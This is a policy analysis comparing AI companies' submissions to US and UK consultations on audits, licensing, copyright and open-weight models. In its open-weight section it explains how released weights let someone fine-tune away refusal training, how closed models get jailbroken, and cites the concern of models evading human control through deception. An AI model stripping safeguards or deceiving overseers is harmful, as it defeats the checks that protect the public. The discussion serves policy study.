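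Commenters also disagreed about whether people outside a company should see the results of its assessments. BSA warned that if companies had to publish their internal assessments, they would make them less thorough and find fewer problems. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) largely accepts this point but uses it to support outside evaluation. It reasons that if internal reviews work best in private, the public needs another source of assurance. It also quotes the engineering association IEEE, which called allowing developers to certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest."

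### The case against licensing

Unlike an audit of a finished product, licensing would let a regulator intervene before a dangerous model existed, but it would also let the regulator decide who could compete. Engine, a commenter concerned about startups, told NTIA that mandatory licensing would probably create a "regulatory moat" protecting large companies. Goodman records that the International Center for Law & Economics, a research organization, warned that licensing could delay new products and even fixes for errors in existing ones.

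OpenAI's version would have avoided part of this problem. A startup that adapted an existing model, or trained one no stronger than a model already shown to be safe, would apparently have needed no license. The proposal leaves open who decides that a model has been "shown to be safe," and on what evidence. If regulators set the threshold for needing a license low, many smaller developers would need one. If regulators accepted a company's own assurance, the leading firms could raise the threshold for everyone by certifying their latest models as safe.

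Support for licensing may therefore combine real concern with commercial interest, and it's impossible to tell from the filings alone how much each matters. Still, OpenAI and Microsoft were willing to accept, at least in principle, a duty that would have applied to them first. In 2026, companies made new proposals on licensing and audits in very different political circumstances.

### Imbue's analysis of the docket

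*Where are the good policy ideas?*, by the AI company Imbue, is the most useful public attempt to read all the comments together. Imbue downloaded the docket, removed duplicates and throwaway entries, and classified the commenters using the information they had submitted. It counted 52 corporations, 31 industry groups, 76 nonprofits, 27 academic groups and 1,262 individuals, and released the dataset.

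Imbue then sorted proposals by whether market incentives align with the public's interests. Where they do, it expects self-regulation to work. Where companies profit from something harmful, it favors enforcement. By this test, many companies proposed the wrong remedy in their filings, because they asked the government to endorse audits or transparency reports without identifying the harm those would prevent. Payroll company ADP, for example, said self-regulation or "soft law" was the best way to drive accountability in the near term. Johnson & Johnson asked for rules that reward companies for finding and fixing errors and don't punish them for problems they discover, except for significant wrongdoing.

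Imbue describes "risk-based" regulation as a near consensus among corporations. The exact phrase appeared in 20 of the 52 corporate comments (38 percent), and Imbue says more companies expressed the idea in other words. The software association SIIA (2023), for instance, asked the government to calibrate policy to each system's potential risks. Imbue found that 27 corporations mentioned NIST, and that every mention of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework or a similar standard was favorable.

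A word count can show how common a phrase was, but companies can mean different things by it. Anthropic's and BSA's approaches both count as risk-based, for example, but Anthropic wanted rules based on dangerous capabilities, which would put the heaviest duties on a few developers, while BSA tied risk to use, which would cover banks and employers. The broader themes in Imbue's analysis depend more on the judgment of whoever read the comments, and Imbue does not report a coding scheme that others could repeat.

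Imbue also had a stake in the argument, having filed its own comment. It says that, of the 20 companies that used the phrase, it was the only one to oppose the approach. It preferred to make companies responsible for the consequences of what they build. Under its former name, Generally Intelligent, it told NTIA that licensing "at this stage" would make it much harder for new entrants and smaller companies to develop AI. This stake doesn't undermine the counts, which anyone can check against the released data, but it is a reason to treat Imbue's verdict on competitors' proposals as a participant's.

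### What NTIA recommended

In its *Recommendations* (March 2024), NTIA asks federal agencies to require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI "as needed," using existing powers or new ones. The agency also proposes national registries of high-risk deployments and AI audits, a database of harmful incidents, and further work on how liability rules apply to AI.

NTIA agreed with the trade associations' main objection, that the audit field was too immature to cover every high-risk system, so it said requirements might need a delayed start. But it rejected the conclusion that government should wait for the field to mature, because it expected mandates to help the field mature faster. Anthropic instead wanted testing capacity to come before a mandate.

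NTIA was more cautious about licensing. It considered certification before release worth exploring for some high-risk systems and models, but thought certifying all AI would be impractical. Goodman notes "strong support from some commentators" for licensing high-risk foundation models, usually to deal with what the report calls "alleged catastrophic risks." The word "alleged" suggests that NTIA was not ready to adopt OpenAI's and Anthropic's account of the danger.

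These recommendations did not bind any company. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 later required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure Anthropic had suggested in its June filing. The match doesn't prove that the filing was the source, and the requirement lost its basis when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

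NTIA's last recommendation was that the government require its suppliers to adopt sound AI practices. NTIA called OMB's draft memo a significant step in that direction.

### OMB's rules for agencies

OMB published the draft on November 1, 2023, and the final version, memo M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. Both divided the riskier government uses of AI into rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses. Under the final text, a use was rights-impacting if the system's output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to essential government services. It was safety-impacting if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Software that ranks applicants for a federal job would be rights-impacting, and software that controls a dam would be safety-impacting.

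To stop agencies from using the definitions to avoid the requirements, OMB listed uses, including hiring, that it presumed to belong in each category. An agency's chief AI officer could rebut the presumption by determining that a particular system did not meet the definition.

Agencies had to follow minimum practices for each category. They had to assess the system's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions, monitor it, train its operators and keep appropriate human oversight. Someone not directly involved in developing the system also had to evaluate it. That person could work for the same agency, so the requirement was much weaker than the third-party audits that companies had debated at NTIA. For rights-impacting uses, agencies also had to look for and reduce discrimination, consult affected groups, notify people harmed by a decision and offer them human review. An agency that could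 not comply by the deadline had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

| | Draft, November 2023 | Final, March 2024 | Replacement, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | The same two | One category, "high-impact" |
| Role of the AI in a decision about rights | "A basis" | "A principal basis" | "A principal basis" |
| Deadline for minimum practices | August 1, 2024 | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
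| Discrimination | Separate duties to assess and reduce it | Separate duties kept | No separate duty; impact assessment covers civil rights |

Adding the word "principal" narrowed the memo. If a manager read every application and glanced at a software score at the end, the draft could have covered that score, but the final memo probably would not. The change resembles the "primary input" test that OpenAI had accepted for hiring in its 2022 paper to EU officials, though the resemblance doesn't show that any company brought about the change.

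A day after the final memo, OMB asked for comments on procurement, including what documentation, data and access to models vendors might provide so that agencies could meet the new requirements. The agencies' duties now affected suppliers too, because an agency that buys a hiring tool may not know what data went into it. OMB's procurement memo of September 2024, M-24-18, therefore told agencies to use their contracts to get the information they needed.

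On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced both 2024 memos with M-25-21, on agency use of AI, and M-25-22, on procurement. M-25-21 keeps a list of uses presumed to be high-impact, along with requirements for testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. It drops the separate duties on discrimination and the option for people to choose a human decision over an AI one. M-25-22 focuses more on competition, rights over government data and avoiding dependence on a single vendor.

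### Discrimination when the customer carries the duty

Companies might be expected to take discrimination more seriously when someone else has to prevent it. A direct test would compare what one firm told NTIA about its own duties with what it told OMB about an agency's duties. The NTIA filings show what companies resisted when the duties might have fallen on them, but they came months before OMB's draft, so they can't show whether Microsoft, Google or Amazon objected to its presumption lists or testing duties.

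Few commenters denied the hazard. Anthropic described using a standard test for social bias, and noted that a professor and seven doctoral students had spent about two and a half person-years building it. The objections were to outside checks. HRPA, commenting on AI in employment, opposed any requirement for third-party audits because accepted standards for evaluating bias did not yet exist. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose members are health insurers, called such audits an immature way to detect or reduce bias. Goodman cites both comments among the arguments against mandatory audits.

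Anthropic treated its own responsibilities differently from its customers'. It wanted mandatory outside testing of its models before release, and described tests for dangerous capabilities in the most detail. It also told NTIA that businesses building on its models should expect some liability for harms from how they use them. Its usage policy prohibited customers from using the model to determine financial eligibility or make criminal justice decisions, both areas where discrimination is an obvious danger. A prohibition reduces that danger if customers obey it, but it leaves the developer with no duty to make the model fair enough for those decisions.

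OMB's memos made the organization that uses an AI system responsible for its effects, much as Microsoft and BSA had asked the EU to do. Companies are unlikely to have objected to that principle. The harder question for a vendor was how much it would have to reveal so that the agency could do its job. In its comments to NTIA, BSA objected to publishing internal assessments, but a vendor could agree with BSA and still give an agency the same documents in confidence. Refusing to do even that would be much better evidence of a double standard than opposing publication, because the agency would then be responsible for discrimination it could not trace to its source.

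## UK consultations, 2023 to 2026: catastrophic risk and copyright

British officials and legislators asked AI companies about a catastrophe that a future model might cause, which could harm anyone. They also asked about the use of copyrighted books, articles and images to train models already on sale, which mainly threatened the owners of those works. A parliamentary committee raised both issues with the same companies in late 2023, so their answers are easy to compare.

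### The white paper and the Lords inquiry

The government published a white paper on AI regulation in March 2023 and invited comments until June. It proposed what it called a "pro-innovation" approach, in which existing regulators, such as those for finance, medicines and data protection, would deal with AI using the powers they already had. It did not propose a new AI regulator or immediate legislation.

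That July, the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, opened an inquiry into large language models. It asked whether the white paper dealt with these models adequately, so the companies' answers also show what they thought of the government's approach. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), drew on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Stability AI, a British developer of open models, contributed, but Anthropic did not.

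Much of this evidence was oral. A company can leave an awkward subject out of a written submission, but a witness has to respond when a committee member raises it, and an evasive reply goes on the record.

Google DeepMind was the most supportive of the white paper. Its vice-president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, said that rules for AI in cars should draw on knowledge of transport safety, and that the same applied to medicine and finance. Microsoft agreed with this approach for applications but wanted stricter rules for frontier models.

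### Catastrophic risk

The committee asked OpenAI how credible catastrophic risk was and whether there were any warning signs. OpenAI said in its *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), dated December 5, 2023, that it took seriously every risk up to "the furthest reaches of superintelligence," but it did not estimate how likely any of them were. It repeated its statement to NTIA that the dangers would grow with models' capabilities.

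When the Lords asked what regulation should look like, OpenAI supported outside red teaming and better tests of dangerous capabilities, which would help policymakers decide which systems should face "heightened safety obligations." It named no such obligation and did not repeat the support for licensing it had expressed to NTIA six months earlier. This position falls between step 3 (voluntary measures) and step 4 (a binding duty).

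Microsoft's policy director, Owen Larter, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on November 14 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023) that someone could misuse the next generation of models to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon more easily. He repeated Microsoft's call to license the developers of such models and the operators of the largest AI computing centers. He also wanted developers to protect their models from theft and share information with governments. This is step 4, but licensing would apply only to models more capable than those already available.

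Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, was more skeptical about the danger. He called superintelligence "sci-fi-style" and, by most accounts, far off, and asked governments to name the specific risks that worried them. Meta had nevertheless tested its Llama 2 model for risks involving biological weapons. Sherman opposed licensing, arguing that only large companies could manage an advance approval process.

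Baroness Harding, a committee member, asked Sherman what he would accept instead and suggested financial audits as a comparison, which he agreed with. Under such a system, companies would have to assess their models against agreed standards and document the results, and a regulator could check their work afterward. This is also step 4, at least for models above an agreed level of risk. Meta therefore accepted a more definite duty than OpenAI did, although it seemed less worried.

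Ghahramani told the committee a week later that companies and governments needed to watch both present and longer-term risks, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for November 21. He welcomed testing by the AI Safety Institute, a new government body, and said AI was too important not to regulate. But he asked for no new duty on frontier developers, which puts Google DeepMind at step 3.

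The committee defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK or tens of billions of pounds in damage. It concluded that language models were unlikely to cause one within three years, but that nobody could rule one out and nobody knew what the warning signs would be. A footnote lists OpenAI among the sources for this judgment, although OpenAI's submission contains no such forecast.

The Lords committee went further than Google DeepMind on the remedy, calling for mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. It said relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be naive. It also considered fears of human extinction exaggerated, and said the government had moved too far toward a narrow focus on high-stakes safety.

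### Near-term misuse and market power

The committee was more worried about criminals using language models to do familiar things more cheaply. Lyric Jain, who ran the counter-disinformation firm Logically, estimated that Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers a whole campaign and the second only its content. Jain also said models' safeguards blocked only 15 percent of disinformation-related prompts.

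None of the companies disputed that misuse was a problem. They differed much more on whether a few firms might come to dominate the market.

| Company | Near-term misuse | Market concentration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Said it monitored its systems for misuse | Did not raise it |
| Google DeepMind | Named disinformation, phishing, toxic content and bias | Described "tremendous competition" among large and small firms |
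| Microsoft | Wanted labels showing when AI made or altered content, especially around elections | Warned that restricting training data would favor very large companies |
| Meta | Said generative AI created "new and different" misinformation risks | Warned that licensing models would favor large companies |
| Stability AI | Said users should understand models' limits before sensitive uses | Saw a "serious risk" of repeating past failures to protect competition |

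Microsoft and Meta each argued that a rule they opposed would hurt competition. Microsoft worried that small developers could not afford training data, but it supported a licensing system for models. Meta objected that such a system would shut out small developers. Both concerns could be valid, though neither company applied the argument to a rule it favored.

Stability AI had the clearest commercial interest in the subject, since it competed with much larger firms. At the committee's first hearing, on September 12, its policy head Ben Brooks said GPT-4 cost about $100 million to develop and called that an insurmountable barrier to entry (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective." The committee quoted him and then recommended that the government "make market competition an explicit policy objective."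 The shared wording is good evidence that Brooks influenced the recommendation. But the committee left out his preference for openness and said the government should not favor open models over closed ones.

### The claim that training needs copyrighted work

Developers typically collect text for training a language model with a web crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically. They then convert the text into short units called tokens and adjust the model until it can predict them. The finished model contains statistical patterns and may not store the original pages, so the legal dispute concerns both the copies developers make in this process and anything the model later reproduces.

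British law lets researchers copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if their purpose is non-commercial. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office proposed allowing this for commercial purposes too. The government abandoned the plan after opposition from the creative industries.

OpenAI told the Lords it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials." It reasoned that copyright covers almost everything people write or draw, including blog posts, forum comments and scraps of code. It said a model trained only on books and drawings more than a century old might be an interesting experiment but would not meet people's needs.

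This is a strong argument against training only on works whose copyright has expired, but it does not show that developers cannot pay for newer ones. OpenAI listed licensed material as one of its three main sources of training data, along with public web pages and information from users and human trainers, and it had a deal with the Associated Press.

Other witnesses argued that licensing could not work on the necessary scale. Ghahramani said nobody registers the copyright status of each item on the web, so a crawler cannot check it. Sherman opposed making developers negotiate with individual rights holders or pay for content that had no economic value to them. The IP Federation said a licensing framework was not feasible for large-scale AI. The committee was less pessimistic, noting that some businesses reportedly already sold access to collections of trillions of words.

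The companies preferred an opt-out system, which lets developers use a work unless its owner objects, whereas a licensing system requires the owner's agreement first. OpenAI and Google said that when collecting training data they would respect robots.txt, a file website owners can publish listing the pages crawlers should avoid.

### The creators' reply

Dan Conway, who led the Publishers Association, called language models "a force for good" at the Lords committee's hearing on November 7, 2023. But he said developers were infringing copyright on a massive scale when they collected, stored and processed books, and that they had used pirated copies from a collection called Books3. The Financial Times said developers had ignored legal ways to get its articles. Richard Mollet of the information company RELX said his firm was developing AI while respecting copyright.

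Getty Images, which licenses photographs, objected that an opt-out reverses the normal rule in copyright law, which requires permission before use. Opt-outs also have practical problems. Ghahramani acknowledged that developers could not yet completely remove a work's influence from a trained model, so an opt-out takes effect only when they train the next one. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, said publishers were reluctant to block some crawlers because they could not tell whether those crawlers also served search engines, which bring publishers readers and revenue. Google's separate opt-out for AI training addresses part of that complaint.

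Jonas Andrulis, chief executive of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, argued against stricter rules on the grounds that developers would struggle to find and delete every protected passage. Someone might quote Harry Potter in a chat, he pointed out, and the chat might then become training data. His example also shows that even if a publisher blocks crawlers from its own website, text from its books can still end up in training data.

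### Harm, law or cost

The companies mostly answered the creators by denying that the harm was unlawful or by arguing that the remedy would do more damage than the harm. They relied less on denying that the creators were harmed.

Microsoft said that mining publicly available, legally accessed works was not infringement, because copyright protects the expression of ideas and not the ideas. OpenAI said copyright law "does not forbid training." Stability AI relied on fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without permission but was of limited help in Britain. Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright scholar at Brunel University London, replied that the British exception for temporary copies was narrow and did not cover language models. She also rejected the comparison between training a model and a person reading a book, because developers copy for commercial gain.

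Microsoft, Meta and Stability AI warned that limiting access to data could make models less accurate or more biased. Stability AI added that a licensing requirement would drive development to other countries. These effects are plausible, but OpenAI's submission and the oral evidence of Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind contain no estimate of what licenses would cost, so the committee could not weigh that cost against creators' losses.

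The companies said much less about whether creators were losing income. OpenAI predicted that AI would help all creators by making them more productive. Ghahramani conceded that creators' concerns were "very valid" if a model reproduced their work exactly, and said preventing this could be difficult. Lord Foster, a committee member, twice asked Larter whether a company that trained a commercial model on copyrighted work should pay the owner. Larter did not say yes or no, and talked instead about the need for large datasets, the exceptions in the EU and Japan, and the danger to competition.

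### The same companies on two hazards

| Company | Catastrophic risk | Training on copyrighted work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Between steps 3 and 4: unspecified safety obligations | Step 3: opt-outs and selected licensing deals |
| Google DeepMind | Step 3: testing with the AI Safety Institute | Step 3: opt-outs |
| Microsoft | Step 4: licenses for future frontier models | Step 2: denied that training infringes |
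| Meta | Step 4: mandatory assessments above a risk threshold | Step 3: control for rights holders through robots.txt |

Microsoft's positions on catastrophic risk and copyright differ most. It was willing to let a regulator stop it from releasing a future model that might endanger the public, but it would not say that it owed anything for the works used to train existing models.

Lawsuits probably explain part of the difference. Getty was already suing Stability AI in London, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A witness who agreed that creators deserved payment could have helped the other side in court, but saying that a future model might help a terrorist did not expose the company to a similar claim. The timing of the costs also differed, since companies would have had to start paying for data immediately, while Microsoft's licensing system would not have covered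 the models the company was already selling.

There are also better reasons for treating the two hazards differently, and a company could sincerely hold both positions. Deaths are irreversible, which justifies testing before release, while a court can later order compensation for an unpaid author.

The companies' different responses to technical obstacles are harder to justify. Ghahramani said society needed more research into AI safety to regulate AI well. When Lord Kamall asked whether developers could keep records of the copyrighted works they used, Ghahramani said this was technically challenging and that Google had chosen opt-outs for that reason. Google DeepMind was researching how to make models forget data, so it had not dismissed the problem. But Ghahramani treated technical difficulty as a reason for more research on safety and for a weaker remedy on copyright.

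### The opt-out proposal and its defeat

The committee sided with the creators on principle, saying companies should not use rights holders' work commercially without permission or payment. It urged the government to resolve the dispute, with legislation if necessary. Sherman had predicted that the courts would need a decade or more, which the committee considered too long.

Donelan (2024), then the technology secretary, agreed in an April reply that language models would bring significant change. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" and said that failing to act amounted to "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices."

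After the July 2024 election, the new Labour government held a consultation on copyright and AI from December 2024 to February 2025. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* lists its four options:

- leave the law unchanged
- require licenses in all cases
- create a broad exception for data mining
- create an exception that lets rights holders opt out, with more transparency from developers

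The government preferred the last of these, which was close to what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI had supported in 2023. The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The vast majority of the creative industries rejected the government's preference, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026). Google told a parliamentary committee that "training on the open web must be free," according to Music Business Worldwide's *UK AI report*. AI companies also made copyright requests to the White House in 2025.

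The dispute then held up the government's data bill, which passed back and forth between the Houses of Parliament. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) describes the compromise, in which the government agreed to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on AI training by March 18, 2026. Twelve days before that deadline, the Lords committee published a second report on the subject. The committee asked the government to rule out the opt-out exception, legally require transparency about training data and help build a licensing market, according to the Copyright Agency's *House of Lords report warns of dangers of unpaid use of content* (2026).

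In its report, the government withdrew its support for the opt-out exception without choosing a replacement. Lawyers disagree about which options remain. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) concludes that the government ruled out a broad exception, while Osborne Clarke considers all the options still open. Computer Weekly also describes the broad exception as ruled out, but adds that a narrower one remains possible.

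Copying protected works in the UK to train commercial AI still requires a license, according to Simmons & Simmons. The companies did not get the exception they wanted, but creators gained no new way to find out who had used their work. Developers can also train abroad, as the previous government's AI minister, Viscount Camrose, acknowledged in 2023. The courts have not settled the matter either. The High Court ruled in Getty's case against Stability AI on November 4, 2025, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that Getty had dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial.

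Frontier safety legislation also stalled. In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the Conservative government kept relying on existing regulators, though it expected that the most capable models would eventually need binding rules. Labour promised in July 2024 to seek legislation covering the developers of those models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. British law still did not require the safety tests the Lords had recommended or the licenses Microsoft had said it would accept.

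## NTIA's 2024 inquiry on open-weight models: the argument over marginal risk

President Biden's October 2023 executive order also required the Commerce Department to report on powerful open-weight models, and the department assigned the work to NTIA. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) opened the consultation on February 21, with comments due by March 27. The agency received 332 written comments (NTIA, 2024).

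The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

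In this inquiry, unlike the 2023 one on audits, NTIA asked directly which risks of released weights were the most severe and which were the most likely. It also asked how those risks compared with those of closed models, other software and other information sources. The companies built most of their case on that comparison, which the government had invited.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

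As OpenAI told EU officials in 2022, a company that runs a model on its own servers can spot and stop repeated abuse. It cannot spot or stop abuse by someone who has downloaded the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malware, someone who has the weights can fine-tune it on examples in which it complies, then share the altered copy. NTIA's report from the inquiry, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), notes that this takes far less money and skill than training a new model. Users can also jailbreak closed models, which means getting around their safeguards, for example by wording a request cleverly. But the company running a closed model can respond with new filters, which do not work reliably on a model that someone else is running.

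A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. A website can take the weights down, but people who already have them can pass them on. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which anyone could remove the model.

The same loss of control has benefits. A hospital can run a downloaded model on patient records without sending them to the developer, and outside researchers can study the model's inner workings.

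Developers can also choose intermediate options, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers. In its comment, as quoted in NTIA's report, Google called openness a "gradient of access" rather than a choice between open and closed. That view is a reason to oppose a rule that treats every release alike, but it doesn't show which hazards Google accepted.

### Marginal risk, worked through with phishing

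Measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds, requires a baseline, meaning a description of what attackers could do otherwise.

Many commenters told NTIA to use this method, including Microsoft, Meta, BSA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, but also Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face cited a February 2024 academic paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. The method was not an industry invention, although some companies drew sweeping conclusions from it. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, told NTIA that developers should be free to release weights "even at the frontier level."

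Meta proposed two baselines for measuring marginal risk, earlier technology and closed models. It illustrated the first with phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to obtain a password or install malicious code. Meta pointed out that phishing is much older than language models and that "malicious actors do not need LLMs to generate phishing content." It accepted that a model could write sophisticated phishing emails at scale, but argued that this does not necessarily increase the risk, because the risk arises only when somebody receives the email and acts on it. Meta therefore argued that defenders should concentrate on that stage, using multifactor authentication and language models that detect phishing.

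This argument combines a claim about risk with a claim about remedies, and the claim about remedies is much stronger. Multifactor authentication protects an employee whether a person or a model wrote the phishing email, and it works against models that are already public. But this doesn't show that the models add no risk. If criminals can send many more convincing emails and defenses stay the same, more people will probably fall for them, even though each victim must still make a mistake.

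NTIA took nearly the opposite view of the same example, saying that help with phishing and similar deception might be the most significant near-term cyber risk from released weights. But it accepted part of Meta's reasoning, noting that attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years and that AI might merely continue the trend.

Meta compared open models with closed ones and argued that private weights can leak, that insiders can steal them and that safeguards on hosted models can fail. This is true, but a closed provider can still sometimes stop an attacker. OpenAI (2024) reported that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It said it could not have done this if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

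Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open models, gave the most precise account of when that advantage matters. It said open weights are riskier than hosted access if three further conditions hold, beyond the model being useful to the attacker in the first place:

- the attacker needs to fine-tune the model in ways the hosted service does not allow
- software can easily recognize the harmful output as harmful
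- the hosted model's safeguards withstand simple attempts to evade them

Phishing meets the second condition poorly because a fake message from a bank looks much like a real one, so a provider may not recognize it. The closed model then offers less protection than it seems to, although a provider might still notice one account producing thousands of fake messages. The conditions favor closed models more clearly when a request is unusual and obviously dangerous.

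### How the baseline decides the answer

In this invented example, a small gang using a newly released open model could produce 2,000 convincing phishing emails in a day.

| What the gang would otherwise use | Emails per day | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| People writing by hand | 100 | 1,900 |
| A closed model, until the provider suspends the account | 1,500 | 500 |
| An open model already released | 1,950 | 50 |

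The new model has the same abilities in every row. A critic can correctly say that it increases the gang's output twentyfold, and its developer can correctly say that it adds less than 3 percent, because they are making different comparisons.

Companies did not all choose the same baseline. GitHub (2024), a code-sharing platform owned by Microsoft, asked NTIA to compare released weights with other AI models and not with a world without AI, which removes the table row with the largest number. But in the same comment, GitHub also wanted evidence of harmful capabilities weighed against what people could find in books and search engines.

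NTIA set a stricter test than Meta's. Its report counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, the risk from other technologies and smaller AI models, and the risk from weights already released. NTIA said the last comparison mattered most for proposals to restrict releases. Such a proposal has to pass all three comparisons, so whether it passes depends on the smallest difference in the table.

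A regulator deciding on a single release should want to know what that decision would change, which is a sound reason to include already released models in the baseline. If criminals have a model that writes 1,950 emails, blocking one that writes 2,000 will protect very few people and deprive everyone else of the new model's benefits.

Regulators can miss a large increase in risk if they apply the marginal-risk test by comparing each new model only with the last one. The model that wrote 2,000 emails a day becomes the baseline for the next, which writes 2,050. After 20 such releases, the gang produces 1,000 more emails a day than it did with the first model, although no release added more than 50. A law that restricts only releases that add at least 100 would never apply. Competing developers can also cite each other's last model as proof that their own adds little.

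NTIA recognized part of this problem. It warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. It also noted that researchers mostly study models after release, so the evidence that would justify a restriction may come too late for the restriction to work.

One possible solution is to judge each release by its marginal risk but also set a fixed limit on total capability, such as the point at which a person without scientific training could make a weapon. A developer then couldn't defend a release that crossed the limit by pointing out that earlier models had nearly reached it. Regulators would still face a hard choice once somebody had released a model beyond the limit, because restricting similar models would then do little good.

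### Conceding the loss of control

Meta conceded several drawbacks of open models in its comment. It said safety problems can be harder to fix in open models because the developer cannot issue patches. It accepted that a skilled developer with enough resources could remove a model's built-in safeguards. When asked whether anyone could regain control of released weights, Meta said a determined and capable actor could overcome every technique it knew of.

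Meta nevertheless concluded that responsible release reduces risk overall, because many outsiders can look for flaws. It said users had reported dozens of bugs and improvements for its Llama 2 model, which led to changes in the next generation. This example shows that outsiders helped Meta build a better model, but not that release reduced risk overall, because anyone who wanted the old flaws could keep the old copy. Most users of ordinary software install fixes because they want to be protected, while a person misusing a model has an incentive to avoid them.

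Meta also relied on a license that prohibited harmful uses, which might restrain companies but would not stop terrorists. Withholding a model's weights was a stronger protection, and Meta had done this with Audiobox, which could imitate people's voices, and with a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. It said "not necessarily every model should be open sourced."

OpenAI agreed that a malicious user with the weights can often remove safeguards. It said developers should test an open model after modifying it in the ways an attacker plausibly would, including by fine-tuning. Testing only the original version can't show whether a model that refuses to help with a weapon would still refuse after a few hours of retraining.

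OpenAI said that if a future model proved too dangerous, the way to reduce the risk of releasing it might be to make society more resilient. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, and power grid operators could get early access to a model to find weaknesses in their own systems. These measures are useful against every model, including stolen ones. They also move part of the cost of a release from the developer to hospitals, laboratories and governments, and OpenAI did not say who should pay or how much resilience would be enough.

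### Which models developers should test

OpenAI wrote of catastrophic risks that "we can't rule them out, nor be certain they're imminent." It cited its own study of GPT-4, which had found no significant marginal risk from the model's help with biological threats. It also described its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy under which it would not deploy a model rated "High" or "Critical" for dangers such as CBRN weapons or cyberattacks unless safeguards lowered the rating to "Medium."

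OpenAI said developers should assess models for catastrophic risk if the models cost "on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars or more," whether or not they planned to release the weights. It said nobody should expect such assessments for cheaper models. It argued that expensive models are likely to be the most capable, and that testing them costs a small fraction of their budget, while the same tests could consume much of a small developer's budget.

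Price is a poor measure of danger over time, although the argument about cost is fair. Hugging Face told NTIA that Databricks had reportedly trained a competitive language model for $10 million. NTIA noted that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several benchmarks. As training gets cheaper, a capability that once cost $300 million may cost $30 million, and under a fixed dollar threshold the later developer would have no reason to test for it. OpenAI could answer that the capability would already be public by then, but that answer again measures risk against a moving baseline. The threshold would work better if it fell with costs, or if a cheap model had to be tested once it matched the performance of an expensive one that had needed testing.

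OpenAI said developers "should" make these assessments and praised the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute, a new government testing body, but it did not propose a law. Nine months earlier, it had told NTIA that it supported registration and licensing for the most capable future models. On the four-step scale, its position on catastrophic risk went from step 4 (a binding duty) to step 3 (voluntary measures). This may not have been a change of mind, since the two inquiries asked different questions, although NTIA also asked about mandatory rules in 2024 and OpenAI left licensing out.

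Meta did something similar. In November 2023 its witness had told the House of Lords that companies could document risk assessments for a regulator to check. In its comment to NTIA, Meta called it "premature" to require specific measurements and benchmarks until experts agreed on them, and advised against "hard law at this time." It wanted Congress to pass a bipartisan bill built on common standards, partly to avoid different rules in different states. Meta had hired outside experts to help it test for chemical and biological risks, so it took the hazard seriously enough to spend money on it. That puts Meta at step 3 for weapons, but it belongs at step 2 for phishing because it disputed that AI adds to the danger.

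Like Google and Anthropic in 2023, Meta criticized computing power as a measure of risk. It argued that smaller, fine-tuned models might become dangerous with far less computation than the executive order's cutoff of 10^26 operations. This is a good objection to the cutoff, but it implies that regulators should look at more models, including OpenAI's cheaper ones. Meta instead used it to argue for waiting until better benchmarks existed.

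### A license for weapons capability

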